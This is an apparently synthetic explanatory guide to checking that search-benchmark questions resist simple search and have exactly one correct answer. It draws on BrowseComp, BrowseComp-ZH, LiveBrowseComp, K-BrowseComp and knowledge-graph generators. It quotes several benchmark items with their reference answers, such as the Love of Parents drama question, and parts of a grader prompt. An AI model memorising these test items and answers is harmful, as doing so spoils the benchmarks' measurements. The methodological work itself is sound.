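# How to check that hard benchmark questions resist search and have one correct answer

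## What the two checks are for

A short-answer search benchmark is a set of questions that measures how well search agents find information on the web. These agents are language models that query a search engine, open pages from the results and use what they read to decide where to look next. Each question has a short answer, such as a name, a title or a date, and an agent's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. The best known of these benchmarks is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes BrowseComp's 1,266 questions as difficult for both people and models, with concise answers that are easy to verify.

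An *item* is a question paired with its *reference answer*, the answer its authors consider correct. A *constraint* is a condition that a correct answer must meet. A benchmark score is useful only if nearly every item is hard to look up and has exactly one answer that meets all its constraints. Benchmark authors therefore run two checks. They test whether a simple search reveals the answer, and they look for other answers that meet the constraints, often by having strong AI agents propose some for people to verify.

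### Starting from the answer

*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, and one of its sample questions shows the usual form. The solver must name a well-known television drama from three facts about its cast. The second female lead entered show business in 1993. The first female lead's current husband comes from Huzhou, in Zhejiang province. The male lead appeared "six years later" on the Spring Festival Gala, the Lunar New Year show on Chinese state television. The reference answer is *Love of Parents*.

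Typing this question into a search engine is unlikely to help, because each constraint fits many people and probably no single page contains all three facts. A solver has to start with one constraint, perhaps by looking for actresses whose husbands come from Huzhou, then go through the dramas they led and look up the other two leads in each. Someone who already has the title can check it in minutes using the cast list and three biographies. The design depends on the answer taking much longer to find than to check.

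Zhou and colleagues recruited ten contributors with master's or doctoral degrees to write the questions by *reverse construction*. This means starting from a known answer, rather than from something the writer wants to know, and writing a question that leads to it. Each contributor chose at least five topics from a list of eleven. For each topic, they picked several facts that reliable sources confirm without interpretation and that are too specific to be common knowledge. They then wrote constraints of time, place, category or description around each fact, usually of at least two of these kinds, and recorded at least one authoritative page linking the constraints to the answer.

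An *evidence chain* is the complete list of pages and facts that leads from a question to its answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of 335 questions that depend on obscure events of the preceding 90 days, required question writers to document every page they visited. The original BrowseComp contains only questions and answers, so Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct the evidence before they could check it.

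Reverse construction doesn't establish that a question has only one answer. The writer of the television question knew that *Love of Parents* met the constraints because they came from its cast. To find out which other dramas met them, the writer would have had to start from 1993 and check every actress who started that year. The writer may also miss ambiguous wording. In this question, "six years later" could mean six years after either 1993 or the drama's broadcast. Difficulty is also hard for the writer to judge, because it is hard to imagine searching for an answer you already have.

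### How an item fails

The first check finds questions that a simple search can answer. Such a question can be good in other ways and still not measure persistent searching, because an agent that stops after one query scores the same as an agent that keeps going. Chen and colleagues ran agents on BrowseComp questions with a *fixed corpus*, an unchanging collection of about 100,000 documents that replaced the live web. With the same retrieval software, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and answered 70.12% correctly, while the open model Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search and answered 10.36% correctly. The two models differ in much besides persistence. But when Qwen3-32B was given the supporting documents, it answered 83.25% correctly, so most of its errors came from not finding the evidence. If one query had been enough for every question, the benchmark would not have revealed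 this weakness.

A model may also answer without searching because it learned the answer in training. Authors can check for this with a *closed-book test*, in which they ask the question with all search tools switched off.

The opposite failure is an item with more than one correct answer. One BrowseComp question asks for the username of the person who wrote a particular story on an internet forum. Chen and colleagues found that three usernames are credited as authors, and the reference answer is only one of them. Each of the other two is a *rival answer*, meaning that it differs from the reference answer but meets every constraint. An agent that returns a rival answer has answered correctly but gets no credit. Chen and colleagues removed 13 questions with ambiguities of this sort.

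Items with more than one valid answer limit the score an agent can expect. Suppose that 30 items in a benchmark of 300 each have one other valid answer, as easy to find as the reference answer. An agent that always finds a valid answer and stops at the first will lose about 15 items and score about 95%. More generally, if a share *r* of the items have other valid answers, and an agent gives the reference answer on these items with probability *p*, its expected score is at most 1 − *r*(1 − *p*), however well it searches.

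Marking error mattered less when agents failed most of the questions, but by May 2026 they no longer did. *LiveBrowseComp* reports scores on the original BrowseComp of 72.1 for GPT 5.4, 69.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68.0 for GLM 5.1. Five points of marking error would be larger than the 4.1-point gap between the first and the last. If the error affected all three equally, their order would stay the same, but it might not, since agents with different habits may settle on different valid answers.

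Easy items inflate scores and rival answers lower them, so a plausible average is no evidence that the items are sound. The remedies also conflict, because making an item harder to search for may well give it more than one correct answer. When a draft proved too easy, Zhou and colleagues had its writer make constraints implicit or disguise the telling words. Replacing a town's name with "a town on the coast" gives a search engine fewer specific terms to match, but many more towns then fit.

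### Why the grader cannot rescue a flawed item

The usual marking procedure prevents the *grader*, the model or person that compares a response with the reference answer, from noticing a good answer that the question writers missed. The grader is usually a language model working from a fixed prompt. Zhou and colleagues took their prompt from BrowseComp and ran it on GPT-4o. *LiveBrowseComp* prints the same wording for GPT-OSS, and Chen and colleagues used it with GPT-4.1.

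The prompt supplies the question, the agent's response and the reference answer, with the reference answer described as "precise and unambiguous". The grader works through four fields:

1. It extracts the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if there isn't one.
2. It explains whether any meaningful difference separates that answer from the reference answer. Here the instructions are strict: "do not attempt to solve the problem", and do not argue for any other answer.
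3. It gives a verdict. "Yes" requires a match, or a number within a small margin of error. Any inconsistency, ambiguity or lack of equivalence means "no".
4. It copies out the confidence that the agent stated, which the experimenters use to see how well confidence tracks accuracy.

Suppose an agent answers the forum question with the second username and links to the page that credits it. The two names do not mean the same thing, so the correct verdict under these instructions is "no", even with the link. The grader can accept an abbreviation or an alias, because those are other ways of writing the reference answer, but it cannot accept a rival answer. Human markers following the same rule would do no better. Zhou and colleagues had people mark the commercial search products by hand, and they too checked whether answers were consistent with the reference answer.

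A grader that tried to solve each question would need to search better than the agents it marks, and a confident, well-written wrong response might persuade it. Comparing each response with the reference answer takes little compute and applies the same standard to every agent. However, the reference answer must actually be "precise and unambiguous" before the first agent runs, and only the people who build the benchmark can ensure that.

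### From keyword questions to BrowseComp

Chen and colleagues note that two standard older question sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, consist mainly of questions that take one step to answer. HotpotQA, also an older set, requires several steps but stays within Wikipedia, which language models are trained on extensively. Zhou and colleagues complain that simple keyword searches retrieve many of the answers in older sets like these, so the sets often fail to test whether an agent can plan a long search.

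Designing questions to resist search became prominent with GPQA, a 2023 benchmark whose title contains the phrase "Google-proof". According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions. Experts in the field scored 65%, while skilled people from outside it scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing among the four options gives 25%.

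"Google-proof" meant something different for GPQA from what search benchmarks need. The outsiders failed GPQA questions because they lacked expertise, and more browsing would not obviously have supplied it. A BrowseComp question requires little expertise, and anyone who reaches the right web pages can find the answer. GPQA's multiple-choice format also kept the problem of rival answers small, because only the three other options could compete with the reference answer, whereas an open-ended question doesn't limit which answers can compete.

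*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the short-answer benchmark SimpleQA, describes how a second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and also judged whether the question had a single, indisputable answer. The authors dropped a question if the two answers disagreed or if the second trainer said no. This works well as long as the second person can answer the question. On a search benchmark, the second person is supposed to fail, at least within a short time, and a failed attempt doesn't show how many answers exist. This is a large part of why later authors turned to AI agents for help.

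By January 2025, both requirements appeared together in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Its 3,000 expert-written questions were meant to have unambiguous, easily verified solutions that no one could find quickly by searching the internet. It was still an academic exam, however, and many of its questions depend on specialist reasoning.

BrowseComp, three months later, made the search itself the task. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises how it was built. Annotators began with a known fact and added qualifiers until, as far as they could tell, only that fact satisfied them. They tried up to five simple search-engine queries to check that none revealed the answer directly. They also confirmed that strong models failed; *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists these as ChatGPT with and without browsing and an early version of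 OpenAI's Deep Research agent. If another person found the answer within ten minutes, the annotator made the question harder. These tests all concern difficulty. The summary describes annotators aiming for a unique answer as they wrote, but mentions no separate search for other correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues added that search in BrowseComp-ZH the same month, and *LiveBrowseComp* followed with a more elaborate version in 2026. Zhou and colleagues write that uniqueness "cannot be fully guaranteed", partly because facts on the web change, and *LiveBrowseComp* admits the same about its own protocol.

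### The order of the checks

A typical pipeline starts with the checks that take the least effort. In BrowseComp-ZH the writer first runs a *keyword screen*, looking for the answer in the top results of simple searches, and then tries the question on models with web access. Next comes a *timed human trial*, in which someone who did not write the question tries to solve it within a limit. The remaining questions go to several AI agents acting as *proposers*. Each of their answers is a *candidate answer* until a *verifier*, a person or a model, has checked it against every constraint. This sequence reduced 480 drafts to 289 items. Leaving the search for rival answers until last saves labour on questions that are too easy to keep. It also makes a repeat search less likely, since any later change to the wording would require one. *LiveBrowseComp* keeps the keyword screen at the writing stage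 but runs the timed trial and the search for rival answers at the same time.

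## Writing constraints that leave only one answer

### What uniqueness means

The television question is sound only if every drama other than *Love of Parents* fails at least one of its three constraints. Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, express this requirement with sets. Let *S*(*c*) be the set of everything that meets constraint *c*. For a question with constraints *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, the answer set is what all these sets have in common:

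*A* = *S*(*c*₁) ∩ *S*(*c*₂) ∩ … ∩ *S*(*c*ₘ)

The question is sound only if *A* has exactly one member. In the paper's example, the constraints are a doctorate from Princeton in 1938, a birthplace in London and a degree from Cambridge. Several people meet each constraint, but the paper gives Alan Turing as the only person who meets all three.

Like most of the researchers who developed this theory, Xia and colleagues generate questions to train search agents. Bad questions probably do less harm in a training set than in a benchmark, but the same definition applies to both.

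Many constraints run through a chain of people or things. "The first female lead's current husband comes from Huzhou" is a constraint on dramas, but it passes through an actress and her husband. *WebShaper* (2025) has a notation for such links, in which *R*(*V*) is the set of all things that stand in relation *R* to some member of *V*. In this example, the chain goes from people from Huzhou to their wives, then to the dramas in which those wives played the first female lead. Several couples may fit the intermediate steps, as long as only one drama remains at the end. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires the clues to jointly identify the final target, but not every entity along the way.

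A question may ask for a property of its target rather than the target itself. One *LiveBrowseComp* question describes a security flaw in an email marketing tool and asks for its year, which is 2020. If a second flaw from 2020 also fitted the description, the question would still have one correct answer. A question can also identify a single target but have more than one answer, for instance if it asks who directed a film that had two directors. So a question has one correct answer exactly when everything in *A* has the same single value for the property asked about.

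Failing to find a second member of *A* is evidence that there isn't one, but it isn't proof. Someone could settle the Turing question by checking everyone who received a Princeton doctorate in 1938, since the number is limited. Most questions have no such list of candidates to check. *REDSearcher* (2026) discards a generated question when an agent finds a plausible alternative answer, and calls this filter "not a formal guarantee of uniqueness".

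### How many rivals to expect

A writer can estimate the risk of a rival answer before anyone searches for one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 20,000 television dramas. Suppose also that 1 in 30 has a second female lead who entered show business in 1993, 1 in 200 has a first female lead whose husband comes from Huzhou, and 1 in 20 has a male lead who appeared on the Gala in the right year. If the three constraints are independent, a drama picked at random meets them all with probability

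1/30 × 1/200 × 1/20 = 1/120,000.

The reference answer meets all the constraints by construction, so any rival must be among the other 19,999 dramas. The expected number of rivals is 19,999/120,000, or about 0.17. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/120,000)^19,999, or about 15%. For *N* candidates and *m* constraints, where *p*ᵢ is the share of candidates that meet constraint *i*, the expected number of rivals is λ = (*N* − 1) × *p*₁ × … × *p*ₘ, and the chance of at least one is close to 1 − e^(−λ).

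A benchmark of 300 such questions would contain about 46 with a rival answer. A fourth independent constraint that 1 drama in 17 meets would reduce the risk per question from 15% to about 1%. An unsuccessful search for a rival also reduces the risk, but only to about 8% if the search would find an existing rival half the time.

Real drafts can be worse than this. Of the 404 BrowseComp-ZH drafts that had passed their difficulty checks, Zhou and colleagues rejected 115 (28%) because a second answer fitted. That rate corresponds to about 0.33 expected rival answers per question, counting only the rivals that somebody found.

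One reason is that constraints are rarely independent. All three constraints in the television question describe actors, and actors often work together again. Suppose the male lead and the first female lead starred together in six other dramas. Those six already meet two of the constraints, so each has a 1 in 30 chance of being a rival. Together they add 0.2 expected rivals, more than all the remaining dramas combined, which raises the chance of at least one rival from 15% to about 31%. A second season with the same three leads would certainly be a rival, unless "six years later" counts from the broadcast.

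If several dramas share the same cast, the writer needs a constraint that differs between them, such as the number of episodes or the year of first broadcast. More biographical detail about the actors would not rule out any of these dramas.

### Where second answers come from

The calculation treats each constraint as a clear test that a drama either passes or fails. In practice, the wording may leave this open.

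Some descriptions don't clearly separate what fits from what doesn't. The television question calls the drama "well-known", but no list of well-known dramas exists, so the word rules out almost nothing. A *LiveBrowseComp* question describes a short film about diaspora and the search for home. Many films fit that description, so the question relies mostly on clues about the names of two production companies to identify this one. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) warns against subjective or vague phrasing even in its instructions for disguising clues.

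An attribute can also have several true values, as with the forum story that has three credited authors. Films have different release dates in different countries, and an actress may have "entered" show business with her first role, her first contract or her admission to drama school. If such an attribute appears in a constraint, each reasonable reading adds candidates. If the question asks for the attribute, a solver can find the right target and still be marked wrong for giving a different true value.

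Shared names cause two errors. A name in a clue may fit several people, so solvers who pick different people reach different answers. A response may also match the reference answer letter for letter but refer to someone else, so the grader accepts a wrong answer.

Other questions are sound when written but become unsound later because they leave out a date. With "current husband", for example, a divorce or remarriage could remove *Love of Parents* from the answer set or add another drama to it. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Korean benchmark with 300 questions written by people, requires a reference date in any question about a fact that can change. *LiveBrowseComp* excludes such facts, including running box-office totals, league standings and chart positions.

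Variant spellings, transliterations and abbreviations count as the same answer, but differences in level of detail are harder. "London" and "Camden" can both be true of one person's birthplace, and a grader with "Camden" as its reference answer may well reject "London" as imprecise. The writer can avoid this by asking specifically for the borough or the city. One *LiveBrowseComp* question goes further and asks for the "exact, case-sensitive name" of a software product. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LoHoSearch* that a single combination of grading prompt and model could be too strict or too lenient, so they average the scores from two such combinations.

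### Hiding a clue without admitting rivals

Adding constraints can rule out every other answer, but each constraint also gives a search engine something to match. Xia and colleagues name two opposite faults. A question is *underdetermined* if its constraints leave several answers, and *overdetermined* if one constraint, or a small group of them, is enough to give the answer.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, make the connection with difficulty exact. They call a subset of the constraints *identifying* if it leaves only the reference answer. An agent needs evidence for just one identifying subset, so the least effort that can solve the question is

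*Q*\* = the minimum of *Q*(*P*) over all identifying subsets *P*,

where *Q*(*P*) is the smallest number of searches that can verify the constraints in *P*. This assumes an idealised solver with no prior knowledge of the question. If one search on words from the question can verify an identifying subset, *Q*\* is 1, however elaborate the rest of the question is.

Adding a constraint to a sound question therefore cannot make it harder, as measured by *Q*\*. Every subset of constraints that identified the answer before still does, and the new constraint may create a subset that takes less searching. If a question is unsound, an extra constraint can remove rival answers.

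Blurring a clue makes rival answers more likely. Suppose the writer replaces "1993" in the television question with "the early 1990s", and the share of dramas that fit rises from 1 in 30 to 1 in 10. The expected number of rivals rises from 0.17 to 0.5, and the chance of at least one from 15% to 39%. Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Marco DeepResearch*, say that most methods of generating hard questions disguise entities this way, and that doing so "inevitably introduces ambiguity".

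The more new candidates a vaguer constraint lets in, the more ambiguous the question becomes. Deng and colleagues give the example of changing 1863 to "the second half of the nineteenth century", which allows fifty years instead of one. *Search More, Think Less* suggests changing "won the Nobel Prize twice" to "more than once", which adds only the International Committee of the Red Cross, a three-time winner. This change adds little ambiguity, but it also hides very little, since a search for multiple Nobel laureates finds the same short list.

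Some disguises hide the keyword without widening the set of candidates. The *LiveBrowseComp* question about the email marketing tool gives the flaw's severity score only as 0.7 points higher than that of another flaw, which the solver must identify first. The solver can then work out the exact score, so no further candidates fit. Deng and colleagues list this kind of arithmetic encoding as one of their five methods, alongside ranges, broader categories, descriptions of a value's properties and statements of what the value is not. Xia and colleagues similarly replace an entity's name with several facts from its web page that together identify it. The drawback is that each hidden name becomes a small question of its own, which may have more than one answer.

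Researchers have tried to define this balance formally. Pang and colleagues require each main clue to leave at least a set number of candidates, and all the main clues together to leave one. Xia and colleagues require that no constraint's candidate set lie inside another's, which prevents any single constraint from giving the answer, but a pair still can. Zhao and colleagues rule this out in part of their benchmark by requiring that removing any one main constraint leave more than one candidate. The illustrative television question comes close to meeting this condition, since any two of its constraints leave between 3 and 33 other dramas on average.

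A question that meets Zhao and colleagues' condition forces the solver to use every main constraint, because each one excludes candidates that the others don't. If a constraint turns out to fit more widely than intended, the candidates that it alone was meant to exclude can become rival answers. A spare constraint would protect against this, but it would also give the solver another route to the answer.

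Generation systems approach the balance by trial and error. Zhu and colleagues start with two or three blurred constraints and add another whenever an AI agent finds a different entity that fits, for up to ten rounds. They then check that the finished wording doesn't give away key names. They argue that the process converges because each new constraint eliminates some of the counterexamples. This reduces the number of rival answers, but the process stops when the agent finds no more, and some may remain. When they reviewed 100 of their questions by hand, including some made by another method, fewer than 10% had a clear mismatch between question and answer. Deng and colleagues blur clues that prove too easy and narrow those that leave a strong agent without an answer.

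### Rules for human writers

People who write questions by hand cannot compute candidate sets, so benchmark authors give them rules instead. These are the main rules of three benchmarks.

| | BrowseComp-ZH | K-BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of constraints | Usually at least two kinds | At least four constraints or reasoning steps | Several steps and several sources, with no fixed number |
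| Protection against easy lookup | Answer absent from the first results page of three search engines | No page about the answer that gives it away directly | Answer absent from the first three results pages |
| Evidence | At least one authoritative page | Public text pages, from several sites where possible | Every page the writer visited |

K-BrowseComp's minimum of four constraints is the firmest rule about quantity, but the number of constraints is a poor guide to whether only one answer fits. Four independent constraints that each fit half of the 20,000 imagined dramas would leave about 1,250, while two that each fit 1 in 200 would leave an average of 0.5 dramas besides the correct one. Lee and colleagues partly address this by also requiring writers to add a constraint whenever another answer could plausibly fit.

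Under the BrowseComp-ZH rules, the writer must revise a question or constrain it further if the answer appears on the first page of search results. Deng and colleagues' argument implies that a further constraint cannot make a sound question harder. It may push the answer off the first page by changing the words the tester types, but the original, easier search would still work. Revising the clue that gave the answer away is therefore better.

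Writers can make a single answer more likely by choosing facts that can be checked against a complete list. One K-BrowseComp question starts from a poem in question 29 of a 2018 mock university entrance exam. It asks for the title of the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection that the poet published in their lifetime. An exam paper has one question 29, and a table of contents has one thirteenth entry, so neither step requires a search for other answers. The remaining risk is that bibliographies may differ on whether a volume of selected poems counts as a collection.

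Another K-BrowseComp question shows that a list helps only if the solver knows which list to use. The answer is a song that is track four on an album released in 2025, has a five-character title and contains the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times. Anyone can check a proposed song against its album and lyrics, but to prove that no other song fits, someone would have to go through every album released in 2025. The count of seven could also vary if a lyrics site shortens a repeated chorus.

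*LiveBrowseComp* takes its starting facts from six structured sources, including databases of films, software vulnerabilities and earthquakes. When a constraint uses a database field, such as a date or severity score, the writer can filter the records and count how many remain. The count is reliable only for what the database covers, and many constraints in the finished questions rely on other web pages.

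A benchmark question can have several correct answers if a complete list of them exists. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) asks for every correct answer and scores agents on how many they find and how many of their answers are right. One of its examples asks which cities in a particular state have Amtrak stations, which could be checked against Amtrak's station list. This design removes the problem of rival answers, but a similar error occurs if the reference list omits a correct answer, because an agent that finds it loses credit.

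### Questions built from a knowledge graph

A *knowledge graph* is a database of entities and the links between them. A program can use it to intersect candidate sets across millions of entities, which a human writer cannot do. Zhao and colleagues built one from the English Wikipedia for LoHoSearch, a benchmark of 544 questions. It has about 7.6 million entities, one for each page, and about 265 million links, one for each hyperlink in the body of a page. For a link from A to B, the candidate set contains every entity of the same type as A that also links to B.

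For about half of the questions, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a little-known entity as the answer and selects three links from it to other entities.
2. It requires each link to have more than three candidates, any two links to share more than one candidate, and all three to share only the answer.
3. It describes each of the three linked entities through one or two further links, chosen so that these leave more than one possibility for that entity.
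4. It checks that none of those other possibilities would single out an answer when combined with the remaining linked entities.

For the other half, the program assembles a denser network of up to ten entities. It then searches the whole graph for any other set of entities with the same types and the same pattern of links, and accepts the network only if it finds none.

This proves that the answer is unique within the graph. Extending the proof beyond the graph requires the *closed-world assumption*, which treats any fact missing from the database as false. Wikipedia doesn't satisfy this assumption. The check will miss an album that fits the question if the album has no English Wikipedia page, if its page omits a producer or names the producer without a hyperlink, or if Wikidata, the database that supplies the types, classifies it differently from the answer.

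Suppose that the graph lacks one in ten true links at random. The program can find a rival answer to a three-link question only if all three of the rival's links are present, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. It would therefore miss about 27% of rivals that have a page, along with every rival that has none. The true rate may be higher for these questions, because Zhao and colleagues choose obscure entities, and Wikipedia's coverage of obscure subjects is probably thinner. Extra links do less harm. Pages link to each other for many reasons, so the program will reject some combinations that had only one answer, which wastes material but doesn't create unsound items.

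Turning the graph into words can also invalidate the proof. The program checks links between particular entities, but the solver sees only disguised descriptions of them. In a question whose answer is the album *The Best of No Angels*, one clue concerns a track by a writer who shares a name with an award winner. The graph links two particular pages, but the written clue fits any songwriter with an award-winning namesake.

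Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the wording can introduce ambiguity, so they also ran search agents on the finished questions and removed those with another valid answer. Annotators then confirmed that 70.8% of the questions had a single answer. For the other 29.2%, they searched thoroughly and found no other answer but could not rule one out.

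## Testing whether a simple search reveals the answer

The keyword screen tests whether searching for words from a question's constraints leads straight to the answer. If a simple search reveals the answer, the question is too easy. Failing to find such a search is only weak evidence that the question resists search, because the tester tries only a few of the searches that a solver might make.

The test has five steps: choose the queries, choose the engines, decide how many results to read, decide what counts as revealing the answer, and then accept, revise or reject the question.

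### Three versions of the screen

BrowseComp's annotators ran up to five simple searches. For BrowseComp-ZH, Zhou and colleagues had the question writers enter three different keyword combinations into each of three search engines. *LiveBrowseComp* requires that the answer not appear in the first three pages of results when someone searches for the question's own text or any trivial rewording of it.

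| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Up to five simple searches | Three keyword combinations | The question text and trivial rewordings |
| Engines | At least one | Baidu, Bing and Google | At least one |
| Results pages | Up to five, at one page per search | Nine, at one page per search | Three for each wording |

At ten results a page, these rules cover up to 50 results, 90 results, and 30 results per wording, respectively. These totals are a poor measure of strictness because a new query can bring up entirely different pages, while the third page of results for an old query mostly contains weaker matches for the same words.

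### Choosing the queries

A question with *m* constraints allows 2^*m* − 1 combinations of them. The television question has three constraints and therefore seven combinations: each constraint alone, three pairs, and all three together. Three keyword combinations cover fewer than half of these, and each can be worded in many ways. A question with five constraints has 31 combinations. No tester will try them all, so it matters which ones they choose. The rarest clue is a sensible place to start. In the television question, that is the husband from Huzhou, which fitted only 1 drama in 200 in the earlier illustration.

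Searching for the whole question is easier to repeat because the tester doesn't have to choose a query. It also catches any page that has copied the question. But a long query full of disguised clues is a weak test when the search engine matches words. A question can pass this test even though a three-word query would find the answer, and the LiveBrowseComp rule would miss such a question.

The question's writer is poorly placed to choose the search queries. A writer who wants the question to pass may pick weak queries without meaning to. They may also use words from the evidence chain that no solver could know yet, so the question fails a search nobody would have made. But the writer is well placed to read the results, because they will recognise the answer under another name or spelling. A team can therefore have someone who hasn't seen the answer write the queries, using only the information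 in the question, and have the writer check the results.

A program can also write the search queries. To collect misleading documents for their fixed corpus, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o break each BrowseComp question into about seven simpler queries that made sense on their own. The same step would produce queries for screening questions without anyone consulting the answer, although they did not use it for that purpose.

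### Choosing the engines and the depth

Zhou and colleagues used three search engines because information on the Chinese web is scattered across platforms, including the encyclopedia Baidu Baike, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and government portals, and engines often fail to index specialist material. A question had to pass on all three engines, so each extra engine made the rule stricter. The regional edition of an engine also matters, and they used the Chinese edition of Bing.

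It makes sense to include the agents' own search engine in the screening, because a question screened only on Google could be easy for an agent that searches elsewhere. *LiveBrowseComp* ran every agent through one commercial search service and lists this as a limitation, since another index might return different results.

Reading one page of results matches how people search. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which users rarely looked past the tenth result, and often not past the third. Agents usually get a short list too. The search tool in *LiveBrowseComp* returned up to ten results per query, and the one Chen and colleagues built returned five. Reading three pages therefore goes deeper than an agent's single search. The extra depth allows for small changes in ranking, since an answer ranked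 twelfth today may be eighth next week.

### What counts as revealing the answer

The simplest test is whether the answer's text appears in the results. It goes wrong in both directions.

An answer's text sometimes appears in search results by chance. The reference answer to the question about the email marketing tool is "2020", and almost any page of results about software flaws will contain that year. Another *LiveBrowseComp* answer is "WorkTime", a product name that an engine may match with ordinary pages about working hours. A chance match doesn't help the solver, so the question should fail only if the result connects the text with what the question describes, as a snippet would if it named the tool and dated its flaw to 2020. A program that rejects every question whose answer appears in the results will reject sound ones, especially those whose answers are years, small numbers or common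 words.

A page can also give the answer without containing the expected text. Chen and colleagues describe a question that asks how many publications an author has, with the reference answer "7". The author's web page may list seven publications and never print the number. Other pages give a date in a different format or paraphrase the answer. Their annotators therefore judged whether a document contained the answer by its meaning rather than by a text match. A screen that searches only for the exact text would miss these pages and pass the question.

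A tester who reads only the search snippets, without opening the pages, will miss some questions that one search and one click would solve. Chen and colleagues found that for 86.5% of the questions, at least one of the documents containing the answer had it within the first 512 tokens, roughly the first few hundred words. A snippet shows much less text.

The hardest case to judge is a result that doesn't contain the answer but reveals the step just before it. In the *LiveBrowseComp* question about the short film, one clue is that a production company takes its name from a 1970s financial planning method in which every budget cycle starts from zero. The method is zero-based budgeting, and the evidence chain includes the company's website. Suppose one search on this clue brings up that site. The question may still pass because the film's title isn't in the results, but the solver would have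 little left to do except look through the company's films.

Checking only whether a simple search returns the final answer will miss questions where the search returns a page close to it. The writer has already recorded the pages in the evidence chain, so if a search returns one of them, the writer can count the steps that remain. Early pages in the chain are harmless, because solvers have to start somewhere. If the search returns the last page before the answer, the question probably takes only two searches, and the writer should better disguise the clue that led to that page.

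### Revising the question and keeping a record

If a simple search reveals the answer, the writer should change the clue that gave it away, because the same search would still work if the writer only added another constraint. Wang and colleagues give an example from LAKEQA, their benchmark in which agents search a large collection of Wikipedia pages and government data. One question relied on a data file with "vadir" in its name, short for Violent and Disruptive Incident Reporting. Anyone who searched for that word would find the file at once. The annotators' rule was to write "violent incidents in New York City public schools" instead, which keeps the meaning but omits the file's name.

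After a change like this, the tester should add queries based on the new wording and also repeat the old ones, since a solver may still guess the word that the writer removed. If the writer can hide the clue only by making it so vague that many other answers fit, they should drop the question.

Nobody can check a screen that left no record. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search with images as well as text, keeps a useful set of details for each search: the provider, the query, the time, and the rank, address, title and snippet of each result. A keyword screen needs a few more:

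- the engine's regional edition, the language and the tester's location
- who wrote the queries, and whether that person knew the answer
- whether the tester opened any pages
- any AI-written summary on the results page, copied in full
- the decision and the reason for it, including for versions of the question that failed.

A benchmark team may not be able to publish all of this. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026), which tests agents through a commercial search service, advises researchers to save the raw responses and release them where feasible, so that others can replay the same results. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), which compares commercial search services, withholds raw responses and page text to respect the providers' policies and page owners' rights. A team under similar restrictions can publish the queries, times and decisions and keep the rest for audits.

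### How much depends on the search tool

The answer to a question can be hard to find with one search tool and easy to find with another. Chen and colleagues measured this on 830 BrowseComp questions, using their fixed corpus of 100,195 documents and two main kinds of *retriever*, the program that picks documents for a query.

The older kind matches words. The standard method, BM25, gives each document *D* a score for a query *Q* by adding up a contribution from each query word *t*:

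score(*D*, *Q*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × |*D*| / *L*))

Here *f* is the number of times *t* occurs in the document, |*D*| is the document's length and *L* is the average document length in the corpus. The constants *k* and *b* control how much repetition and length matter. The tenth occurrence of a word adds less to the score than the first. IDF(*t*), the inverse document frequency, is large for rare words and small for common ones, so "Huzhou" counts for far more than "actress". A query word that is missing from the document adds nothing, even if the document says the same thing in other words, such as "made her screen debut" instead of "entered show business".

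The newer kind is an *embedding retriever*. It uses a neural network to turn each document into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network is trained to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. The retriever also turns the query into a vector, then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to it. It can match "a town on the coast" with a page about a seaside resort that never uses the words "town" or "coast". Replacing the revealing words in a clue is therefore a weaker defence against an embedding retriever than against BM25.

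Chen and colleagues gave each retriever the complete question as its query, much as the LiveBrowseComp rule requires. They then measured *recall*, the share of the documents containing a question's answer that the retriever places among its top results. Each question has 2.9 such documents on average. Qwen3-Embedding is a family of embedding models in three sizes, and ReasonIR-8B is an embedding model trained for queries that need reasoning.

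| Retriever | Recall in top 5 | Recall in top 100 | Recall in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.4% | 6.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 8.5% | 30.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 13.0% | 47.3% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 18.5% | 55.8% | 83.5% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 15.3% | 49.7% | 78.9% |

With BM25, the questions look almost impossible to search for directly, but the largest Qwen3 model's top-five recall is 13 times higher, at 18.5%. Because recall is averaged over questions, at least 18.5% of the questions had a document containing the answer among the first five results. Adding a *reranker*, a second model that reads the first 100 results and reorders them, raised top-five recall to 42.5%. So for at least two in five questions, a single search on the full text could bring a page with the answer into the top five, even though BrowseComp's annotators had already tried simple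 searches on these questions.

These figures probably overstate how easy the questions are on the open web, because the corpus is small and Chen and colleagues included the evidence for every question. When they enlarged it to 9.8 million documents, still far fewer than the web holds, the largest Qwen3 model's top-five recall for all supporting documents fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, while BM25's rose from 1.2% to 2.2%. A solver can also open a document that contains the answer without recognizing it. For example, someone who finds a list of seven publications may not yet know that this is the right author.

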